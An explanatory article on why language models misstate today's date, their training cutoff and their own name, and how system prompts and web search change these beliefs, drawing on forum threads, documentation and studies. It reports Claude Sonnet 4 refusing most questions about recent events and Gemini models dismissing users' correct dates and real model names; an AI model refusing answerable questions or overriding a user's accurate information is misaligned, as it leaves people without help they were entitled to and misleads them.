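# How web search changes what language models believe about their own version and today's date

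## What a model can know about its own date and version

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text that their developers collect up to a certain date. The developers then spend months refining and testing a model before they release it, and people use it for months or years afterward. The finished model has no built-in way to track the date. Relying only on its training, a model will often give a past year as the current one, identify itself as an older model, or treat newer models as made up. Many models can now search the web, which often corrects these errors but sometimes leaves them unchanged or adds new ones.

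In April 2025, a user of Google's Gemini 2.5 was fixing a script whose output had timestamps from 2025. In its reasoning text, which a model writes before its answer, Gemini called these dates "far in the future" and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's machine. The user replied that the date was 3 April 2025. Gemini then listed possible explanations for this reply in its reasoning text, with a typo as the most likely, and its answer gave the date as 3 April 2024, "according to my internal system clock and calendar data". The user posted the exchange on Google's developer forum under the title *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), and another member pointed out that language models have no system clock. The day and month in Gemini's answer almost certainly came from the conversation, and the year came from training.

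### Three dates

The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. It is approximate because the data may include some later material. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, gives January 2025 as the cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro and adds that the company may update its models after that date. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes one date up to which each model's knowledge is reliable and another for its training data as a whole. For Claude Opus 4.6 these are May and August 2025, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a marketing blog's compilation from developers' documentation.

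The *release date* is the day a model becomes available to users. The *date of use* is the day someone prompts the model, and it gets further from the fixed cutoff over time.

Gemini 3 Pro shows how far apart a model's training cutoff, release and use can be. Google's cloud documentation page *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 18 November 2025, a gap of more than nine months. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) records a user questioning the model on 12 February 2026, over a year after the cutoff. Google's notice *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* set 9 March 2026 as the model's last day in its developer services. On its cloud platform, Google set the last day as 26 March, almost fourteen months after the cutoff.

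Other models have shorter gaps between cutoff and release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a listed cutoff of 1 December 2025 and came out less than five months later, on 23 April 2026. But a higher version number doesn't always mean more recent data. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026, builds on Gemini 3 Pro and has the same January 2025 cutoff, about sixteen months before its release.

A model cannot look up its own training cutoff either, so the date it gives may be wrong. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had selected GPT-5.5 asked for its cutoff and got June 2024 in one product and August 2025 in another. Neither date matches the documentation. A member of OpenAI's staff listed three possible explanations: the model's self-description was outdated, the request went to a different model, or the documentation was inconsistent. The staff member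 wrote that the company's internal team had been asked, and promised an update.

### Where the date and the name can come from

A model can draw on four sources of information about its version and today's date. The first is *stored knowledge*, which it can produce from its weights alone (the numbers that training adjusts). The other three appear in the *context*, the text the model can read in one conversation. The context includes the user's messages and may include a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation. If the model has a *search tool*, which lets it query the web, the context also includes the search results.

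| Source | Today's date | The model's own name |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | No, only a guess | Only if the developer trained the name in |
| System prompt | Yes, if somebody puts it there | Yes, if somebody puts it there |
| User's messages | Yes, true or false | Yes, true or false |
| Search results | A lower limit: today is no earlier than the newest page | Names of many models, with no mark on the one now running |

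A model's stored knowledge cannot contain the date of a conversation that takes place after training. It can contain the model's name, but web pages about a model's launch mostly appear after the training cutoff, so the developer has to add the name on purpose. Microsoft's *Data and Privacy*, a help page for customers who run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, describes wrong answers about the version as expected behaviour, since a model has no built-in way to check which version is running. It tells customers to check their list of deployments instead. An older Microsoft answer, about GPT-4 naming GPT-3 as OpenAI's latest model, lists three ways to supply the right name: the system prompt, retrieval (fetching documents and placing them in the context when a question arrives), or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

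The system prompt is the simplest of these. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) reproduces a prompt from July 2024 into which the software inserted the current date. The prompt gave August 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge and told the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. This nearly fixes the wrong year in two sentences. Sometimes developers must also add specific facts. The software developer Simon Willison compared Anthropic's published prompts on his weblog and found that the one for Claude Opus 4.6 stated who the president of the United States was, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

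These remedies depend on the product through which the model is used, so the same model can give the right year in one product and the wrong year in another. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt in the company's own apps supplies up-to-date information, such as its current models and products. An earlier version of the page gave the current date as the example. That prompt does not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model directly, so the operator has to write one. Google's products also differ. A member of the Gemini 2.5 thread explained that the Gemini app comes with tools, including search, while AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, offers none until the user switches them on.

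A model also has no independent way to check what its system prompt says. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used this to assign identities to GPT-4o, which they called through the API. They had it match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" with words such as "I" and "mine" or "they" and "theirs". When one line in the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, 98% of its pairings fitted a ChatGPT identity. When the line identified it as Gemini, only 6% did. A system prompt can also become outdated. In *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, a user of Google's coding assistant complained that it kept replacing the names of newly released models in their project with the name of an older preview. The user blamed instructions that mentioned only the preview.

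### Four errors

In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 gave the year as 2024. Such errors occur largely because a model treats the end of its training data as the present.

A model may name its developer correctly but get its own version wrong, often because its training text describes older models. A user who had chosen Claude Opus in Antigravity, a Google coding tool, asked which Claude model was answering and got "Sonnet 4.5", another model in the family. The user suspected that the tool had secretly switched models, but a reply in the thread, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, said the cause was that Anthropic's own app puts the model's name in the system prompt and Antigravity does not. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, responded similarly to a complaint in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*. It denied ever swapping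 models and noted that users had seen the same unreliable answers when they called Anthropic's API directly. This makes it more likely in general that the model is misnaming itself, but in any single case the user can't tell from the wrong name alone whether the software called a different model.

Models sometimes name the wrong developer. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models and found that more than a third identified themselves at least once as another company's model or as part of another model line (the post gives the count as both 36 and 38). In one example, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had no system prompt and answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. Newer models still make this error, some far more often than others. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, an undated dataset of 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages, 84.5%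 of answers named the right company and 8.2% named a different one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI 77% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were right every time. ZenMux scores only the company, so a Claude Opus that calls itself Sonnet counts as correct.

A model may deny that a newer model exists even when it encounters its name. Gemini 3 Pro described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional in its reasoning text, although its prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026 and its search results included both names. Simply not knowing about newer models is a milder error. When the user in the OpenAI thread told GPT-5.5 to answer from its training data without searching, it named GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the latest OpenAI model it was aware of. That answer was badly out of date, but it did not rule out later models.

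The four can occur separately. For example, a model's system prompt may include the correct date but not the model's name, or a model may identify its developer correctly but give a date that is off by a year.

### What "belief" means here

Here, saying that a model *believes* something means that it is consistently disposed to state it and act on it, with no claim about inner experience. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 believed that the year was 2024, since it gave that year when the subject came up and had already blamed a clock on that basis. Acting on a wrong date can waste a lot of time. Another member of the same thread described asking for help with a Windows network problem. The model repeatedly blamed a wrong system date, and the user looked for the fault before realising that the model had the date wrong.

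"Consistent" is the demanding part of the definition. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the current year in two ways. The *stated year* is the one a model gives when asked directly, averaged over ten wordings of the request. The *implied year* comes from grammar. The researchers gave the model the fragment "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the probabilities of the next word. The implied year is the first year *y* for which

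p(was or were | *y*) < p(is, are or will | *y*),

that is, the year at which the past tense stops being the likelier continuation. They then put a different current year in the system prompt. Across 351 target years, the stated year moved to the target 94.6% of the time and the implied year 1.7% of the time. A model told that it is 2040 may thus answer "2040" and still continue "In 2035 there" with "will be".

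The result is a good reason not to treat a correct answer to "What year is it?" as proof that the model uses that year in everything else it does. Verb tense in a sentence fragment is a narrow behaviour, though, and a model that keeps an old implied year might still date a letter correctly.

### How a search can change a belief

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the January 2025 cutoff and recommends the company's search tool for anything more recent. A model that has the tool must still complete five steps to correct a belief, and each can fail. Suppose somebody asks Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, "Are you Google's newest model?", and the system prompt doesn't include the model's name.

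1. *Deciding to search.* The model has to call the tool instead of answering at once. If stored knowledge supplies a ready answer, it may never make the call.

2. *Wording the query.* The model writes the search terms itself, out of the same stored knowledge that needs correcting. An old year or an old model name in the query will tend to bring back old pages.

3. *Receiving pages.* What comes back depends on the search engine and on the web. The pages may be current and accurate, or they may be outdated, mistaken or about something else.

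4. *Believing them.* If the pages disagree with stored knowledge, the model has a *knowledge conflict*, and its answer may follow either side. It can reject a true page as well as accept a false one.

5. *Applying them to itself.* Say that the search has gone well, and the model has accepted a page announcing Gemini 3 Pro as Google's newest model. It still has to connect that name with itself, and nothing on the page can make the connection. If its stored knowledge suggests that it is Gemini 1.5, it will conclude from an accurate page that it is out of date.

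## Why models take the end of their training data for the present

People usually write from the point of view of the day they are writing. A news article from 2019 refers to 2018 as last year and uses the future tense for 2020. A language model learns from billions of such texts, written at different times, the latest of them shortly before the training cutoff. In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University published a study of which time a model treats as the present and how it comes to do so. They found that a model acquires its implied year and its stated year at different points in training.

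### The implied year

In *pretraining*, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions. A base model will almost certainly continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and will most likely continue "In 2045 there" with "will". Suppose a model gives past-tense verbs a combined probability of 60% after "In 2021 there" and present and future verbs 35%, and that the figures are 40% and 55% after "In 2022 there". The model's implied year is the first year for which past-tense verbs are no longer more probable than present and future ones, which in this example is 2022.

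The test uses only five verbs, but in every model they received more than 90% of the probability on average. The test groups present-tense verbs with the future because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "there is an election next month".

Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the training cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years. It was too early for eight models, correct for four and a year late for one. When the prompt also included a month, the average error was 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from one model, whose verbs did not switch tense until January 2029.

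The researchers compared their test with an older one from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which uses *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions a model predicted best. Using that month as the estimated cutoff gave an average error of 2.71 years for the same 13 models.

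The comparison is a little unfair because the older perplexity method was meant to find how old a model's knowledge of a particular source is. That knowledge can match the 2019 version of Wikipedia best even though the model's training data run to 2023. For five older models, the method was only six months off. The errors of three to five years came from newer models, for reasons that also help explain why models' estimates of their own cutoffs are wrong.

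The switch of tense also appeared in other sentences, including twelve in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015". The researchers looked for its origin in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes that data. OLMo 2 is pretrained first on general web text and then, for a shorter stage, on selected, higher-quality text. The researchers counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples from both stages, and worked out the implied year of the text itself.

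| | Implied year, stage 1 | Implied year, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Text: exact phrase "In [year] there" plus a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Text: year and verb in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

When the pretraining text changed, the models' implied years changed with it, then stayed the same through all the later training. This is good evidence that a model takes its implied year from the tenses in its pretraining text. Writers in that text rarely use the past tense for years after the cutoff, so the model treats those years as the future.

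A base model can use tenses as people did in 2023 but still name officeholders and prizewinners from several years earlier. The researchers asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at their 2023 cutoff only 4% of the time. In 81% of cases they gave a real but older answer, and in the rest they made one up.

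### The stated year

A base model's answers are inconsistent and uncertain when it is prompted for the current year. The researchers gave OLMo 2 ten such prompts, including "Today, the year is". After pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned a probability of only about 6% to the year it gave. The most frequent year in its pretraining text was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, both long before the cutoff.

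The answer became consistent after *supervised fine-tuning*, the phase following pretraining in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. The same model then gave 2023 every time, with an average probability of 60%. Because 2023 was both the year of the cutoff and the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples, the researchers changed the examples to find out what had caused the shift.

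One experiment removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The model trained on the remainder still settled on a single year, 2021, though one of the ten prompts produced no year. The control model, trained on the full set, gave 2023. Practice in following instructions is apparently enough by itself to make a model settle on one year, but not enough to bring it all the way to 2023.

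In the other experiment, they kept all the examples but shifted the years in them by a fixed amount for each of eight models, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Each model stated a current year within one year of its shifted target. The model whose examples had moved forward by 200 years gave the current year as 2223.

The fine-tuning data are therefore a second source of wrong dates, separate from the pretraining text. If a developer reused two-year-old conversations, the model might well give a date earlier than its cutoff. The experiments didn't test that case directly, but it is a fairly natural inference from the results for the shifted models.

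### Different mechanisms

The two years also seem to come from different processes inside the model. For the implied year, the researchers ran the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a prompt containing one year and replaced a single learned direction in its internal activity, at the position of the year's last digit, with the corresponding part from a prompt containing another year. The model's choice of tense then followed the substituted year. When they replaced a random direction instead, the tense was right in only 14% of cases, which is the share in which it should have stayed the same. The researchers compare the way a model finds the tense for a year with the way it recalls facts, such as the capital of a country.

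The researchers found no stable process for the stated year. They switched off parts of the model one group of layers at a time and measured how the answer changed. Which parts mattered most depended on whether the prompt was a question or an unfinished line, and on whether it mentioned the year or the date. Often the most influential position was the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time. For the implied year, the same kind of test consistently pointed to the year in the prompt. Failing to find a single mechanism for the stated year doesn't prove that none exists, but it fits the rest of the evidence that the stated year is a superficial behavior added late in training.

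### Attempts to change the year

If the two years have separate origins, correcting one may not change the other. The researchers tried three ways of moving the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to a new year.

The simplest method was a system prompt that gave the current year, tested for every year from 1900 to 2250. A model without special training stated the year it was given in about half of these 351 cases. The 94.6% success rate mentioned earlier came from another version, which was fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" throughout. It had apparently learned to take the date from the system prompt, even though that prompt had given the same year throughout fine-tuning.

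The implied year matched only five of the 351 targets in the version without the special training and six in the version with it. It stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target, so the few matches were with targets already close to it.

Fine-tuning on shifted years did somewhat better. The implied year matched the target of 2029, reached 2040 for a target of 2041, and reached 2050 for a target of 2058. For the more distant targets of 1988 and 2223, it stayed at 2020 and 2022.

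The third method, editing the model's weights directly, did not reliably move both the stated year and the implied year, and neither did the other methods. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year hit every target but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023.

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is very small, so the researchers repeated the system-prompt test on newer and larger models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

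| Model and parameters | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
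| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

These results differ from those for OLMo 2. In two of the models, the implied year followed the prompt more often than the stated year did. In the largest Qwen model, the implied year followed the prompt in more than half of the cases, so the figure of under 2% doesn't apply to all models. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the largest Gemma model did far worse on the stated year than the next largest. A perfect score on the stated year is little guarantee of a good score on the implied year.

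### What carries over to search

The researchers gave their models no search results, so any conclusion about search is an inference from the fact that system prompts and search results both reach the model as text in its context. If one line of context can change the year a model states, a page with a clear recent date should often be able to do so too.

Search probably works less well than a system prompt. A system prompt can state the year, while a search result usually gives only a publication date, from which the model must infer that today is no earlier. In the study, training with dated system prompts raised the success rate from about half to nearly 95%. A model may need similar training with dated search results, and developers differ in how much they provide.

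The results on the implied year suggest that a model might read a page from 2026, correctly give the year as 2026, and then write that a product released in 2025 "will" come out. The study didn't measure tense in full answers, however. It tested a few words of grammar in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger and have had far more training in using tools. They may handle this better, as the largest Qwen model did, but the study doesn't show whether they do.

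### Why a model may misjudge its own cutoff

Training data thins out before the cutoff because people keep writing about any given month for years afterward. When a developer collects the data, there are still relatively few articles, discussions and encyclopedia entries about the last few months. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only up to January 2025. Thin coverage could also partly explain why Gemini 3, with a cutoff of January 2025, insisted to a user that the year was 2024.

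Old text also keeps reappearing in new collections. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Cheng and colleagues found that a crawl from 2023 could contain many versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016, often as copies on other sites. The software developers use to remove duplicates missed some copies that differed only in spacing. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a complete Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the data were versions from before 2023. The model predicted the versions from mid-2019 best.

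The number of copies of a text in the training data seems to matter a great deal. The Pile, a widely used training collection, deliberately includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the models trained on it predicted that month's versions of the articles best. When developers trained the same kind of model on the collection without the duplicates, the best-predicted month was earlier.

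A model can give outdated answers even when it has learned newer ones. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, on questions whose answers had changed several times since 2000. Its answers best matched those that were correct in 2019. The researchers then fine-tuned it on answers from 2022, choosing mainly questions that it already had some chance of getting right. Its score on other questions, measured against 2022 answers, rose by up to 62%, even though the prompts contained no date. Because the fine-tuning hadn't included those questions, the gain suggests that the model already had much of the newer knowledge but hadn't been using it by default.

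When a model's training data are secret, researchers have to infer its cutoff from its behaviour. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, whose answers they judged too unpredictable to guess before the event. The model that drafted the questions also graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped. For xAI's Grok 4, scores stayed near 1.7 until November 2024, xAI's stated cutoff, and then fell sharply.

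Most models' scores fell in steps. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps correspond to separate phases of training. However, twelve models from nine companies first drop in the same month, February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine companies ended a phase of training then. A change in the web would explain the coincidence better. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), an earlier study that tested models on daily news, found a faster decline after September 2021. It suggests that training collections may contain too much text from before that date, and that many websites may have blocked data collectors after ChatGPT became popular. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which would fit a drop a few months later. Harder questions seem a less likely cause, because Grok 4's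 score did not fall in February 2023.

Refusals make these measurements less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47% of the questions in its middle period and 95% in the last. A model that has learned to refuse questions about events after a certain date will score poorly on them whether or not its training data cover those events.

Different methods can give results that are years apart for the same model. The results below for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters come from van Adrichem and colleagues and Pęzik and colleagues.

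| Method | Cutoff of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Meta's documentation | December 2023 |
| The model's own answer | December 2023 |
| Switch of verb tense, by month | April 2023 |
| Drop in score on news questions | March 2023 |
| Best-predicted versions of Wikipedia | May 2019 |

The verb tense and news question tests have almost nothing in common, yet both put the effective end of the training data eight or nine months before the official one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends the release date as the only strict upper limit.

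Models are also poor judges of which facts they know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the harder facts, where guessing would give about 27%, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the middle of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023.

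The researchers also told the models to answer as if it were an earlier date. GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. As in the Stanford experiments, a date in the prompt changed how the model described its position in time much more than it changed the model's underlying behaviour.

When users ask models for their cutoff, they tend to give a date that is too early. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models for which the developer has published a cutoff. When asked, seventeen gave an earlier date, six gave the same month, and none gave a later one. Thin coverage of the last months in the training data can explain a small gap, but some gaps are much too large for that. Grok 4 gave late 2023, which is about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, gave September 2021. OpenAI's own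 figure is July 2024, and the model's score on news questions did not drop for events before September 2023. September 2021 is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and GPT-OSS-120B most likely learned the date from text by or about that older model.

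## Why models name an older version or another company's model

GPT-OSS-120B probably learned its wrong cutoff from text about an older OpenAI model. A model can learn a wrong name the same way, from text about an earlier version or another company's assistant. A search result can also supply a false name, but the errors below occur without search.

### The right family but the wrong version

Developers often choose a model's public name after collecting most of its training data. APIYI, which resells access to other companies' models, explains in its help pages that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished training before anyone called it that. Its training data may already contain the names of older versions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model answers with a name from that data.

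APIYI gives no evidence for this, but the dates are consistent with it. By January 2025, when Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge ends, people had been writing about Claude 3.5 Sonnet for seven months, and Claude Sonnet 4 was four months from release. Sonnet 4.5's training data therefore probably contains a lot about 3.5 Sonnet, less about Sonnet 4, and almost nothing about Sonnet 4.5 itself.

If this explanation is correct, a model should usually name its family correctly, because the family name is older than the model, but get its version wrong. Lehr and colleagues found that pattern in four reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model four questions, 20 times each, through the API and without a system prompt. In one question, they asked which AI model was answering. In each of the other three, they asked which version of Claude, Gemini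 or GPT it was, so in most cases the model had to correct the family named in the question.

The models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials and never gave their exact names. All six failures came from the two OpenAI models, which misidentified themselves four times and refused to answer twice. The study did not vary the models' training, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it. Perhaps the developers of these four models had not trained a version name into them.

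GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models without reasoning, were much easier to mislead. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. It denied being Claude only once, when it called itself GPT-3. Gemini 2.0 Flash also usually agreed that it was Claude, though each model usually denied being the other. In ChatGPT's web interface, where the system prompt names the model, GPT-4o corrected the false premise every time.

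### How often models name another company

A 2026 survey, *who do llms self identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. It asked each question five times without a system prompt and excluded services that secretly add text to the user's message. About 60% of the models gave a name from outside their own family at least once, but only about 8% of all answers contained such a name. For the median model, the share was less than 1%.

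These figures are compatible because each model answered 320 times. A model that gets its name wrong in only 0.3% of answers has a 62% chance of at least one error in 320 independent tries:

1 − 0.997³²⁰ ≈ 0.62.

The share of models that are wrong at least once depends heavily on how many times they are asked. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models said another developer had made them. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek, four Anthropic and two some other company, and some named more than one.

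Models claim a false identity far more often when questions are designed to confuse them. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, held up to 120 such conversations with each of 16 models. Depending on the model, between 0% and 82% of conversations included a direct claim to a false identity, and most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These rates measure how easily someone can lead a model to give a wrong name, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Another AI model judged the answers, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand and found that it did not reliably separate direct claims from hedged or role-played ones.

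Krishna and Jain also found large differences between successive versions of the same model. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest that the developers added more training on identity, but they did not test this. An earlier case also fits this explanation. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to an OpenAI link. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) later tested Spark for *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, and it answered every question about its identity with the same correct introduction.

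### Where the other names come from

iFlytek blamed Spark's error on training data that many developers share. After ChatGPT's release, the web filled with its answers and with discussion of it. *who do llms self identify as* proposes that a model trained to act as an assistant, with little information about which one, took on the identity of the best-known assistant. As more assistants appeared in web text, models had more identities to choose from.

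A model may be able to acquire a name without training on the answers of the model it names. This is a conjecture, but there is some evidence for it. A commenter on *Some models don't identify with their official name* wrote that some models trained on text from before 2022, and fine-tuned on examples containing no name, call themselves Siri or Alexa. Probably nobody trained them on many answers from Siri. A commenter on another post cited an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on facts such as Hitler's favourite foods and musicians came to identify as Hitler. Evidently, a model can use indirect clues to infer who it is supposed to be. A model that has read a lot about Claude might similarly infer from its own polite, cautious manner that it is Claude.

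The language of a question affects which name a model gives for itself. In the survey of 190 models, Claude Opus 4.8 named another model only when asked in Chinese. Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often got their name wrong in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Chinese web text probably contains more answers from Chinese assistants, which would explain why Claude sometimes calls itself Qwen or DeepSeek in Chinese. Developers may also do more to train a model to state its name in the languages they expect its users to speak. The survey did not test either explanation.

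A more controversial explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. If those outputs include "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", the new model can learn to say the same. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time, which suggests a particular source. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names and the most common accounted for less than half, which looks more like the lack of a settled identity.

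Writing style provides evidence that does not depend on what a model calls itself. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) used three detectors that infer who wrote a text. All three attributed the writing of Kimi K3 and of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, almost entirely to Claude. The paper also cites an advisory from US agencies reporting that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. In addition, it cites Anthropic's report that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign to extract outputs from Claude Opus 4.8.

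Even for Kimi K3, the name alone would have been poor evidence of how the model was trained. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* describes asking K3 who it was ten times on 17 July 2026, with an empty system prompt. K3 answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. On 20 July it answered Kimi all ten times, and a wider set of 40 answers contained no claims to be Claude. The post suggests that Moonshot may have made a fix on its servers, but K3's training history was the same on both days. The post also cites a study by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one wording of the question.

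A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. An inconsistent wrong name doesn't rule it out. In June 2026, users reported that Claude Opus 4.8 called itself Qwen in Chinese. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* argued that this was an identity bug, partly because distillation would have produced a more consistent error. That argument is weak because K3's answers were also inconsistent. Contaminated web text is still the more likely cause, because Claude gave the wrong name only in Chinese.

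Li and colleagues tested whether wrong names were signs of copying in an earlier generation of models. They put up to 77 questions to each of 27 models, and seven misidentified themselves in some way. For these seven, the researchers compared how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech appeared in the model's answers and in those of the model it had named. The frequencies differed, so they concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations and not signs of copying. The comparison is good evidence that these models were not rival products under new labels. It can't exclude distillation, because a developer could train a model on some of a rival's answers without giving it the same mix of nouns and verbs.

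### Why a model denies that newer models exist

A model that denies the existence of an unfamiliar model is treating its stored knowledge as a complete list, which is reasonable for the period that the training data cover well. Suppose those data mention 95% of the major models released in that period. If a user asks about an unfamiliar model that supposedly came out then, its absence multiplies the odds that it exists by

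P(absent from data | exists) / P(absent from data | does not exist) = 0.05 / 1 = 0.05.

For a model released after the cutoff, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and absence from the data is not evidence. A model that assumes its training data runs up to the present will use 0.05 instead of 1.

This account is a conjecture, but it fits the evidence on dates. Gemini 3 Pro described GPT-5.2 as fictional even though its prompt contained the correct date. The Stanford experiments help explain how this could happen, because a date in the prompt often changed the stated year but not the implied year. Similarly, a model might give the year as 2026 and still treat an unfamiliar name as if no time had passed since training.

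When a model writes code, outdated names can change how a program works. Google's coding assistant kept replacing new model names with an old one, possibly because its instructions were outdated, though outdated knowledge from training could cause the same error. If the programmer misses one of these replacements, the program sends its requests to the older model, which may have different prices and abilities. The program then breaks when the provider withdraws that model, which can happen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lasted less than four months in Google's developer services.

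### Disputes over which model is answering

When a new model gives an old name, people paying for it sometimes conclude that they are getting the old model. In *What the hell?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who had chosen Claude 4 wrote that it handled difficult changes worse whenever it reported being version 3.5. Starting a new chat brought back the name Claude 4 and good results. The user suspected that Cursor or Anthropic was switching to an older model when demand was high.

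A reply on the thread said that switching would be pointless because the two models cost the same. Another message said that at equal prices nobody would choose the older model, so the newer one would be overloaded. Neither the price argument nor the user's comparison settles the matter. When judging the model's work, the user already knew which name it had given, and a new chat also clears the context, which can improve the results by itself.

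Cursor gave a fuller answer in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, attributing the old name to training data about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user objected that the model did not know that newer Claude models existed. The real Sonnet 4.5 would probably not know either, because its reliable knowledge ends before Claude 4 came out.

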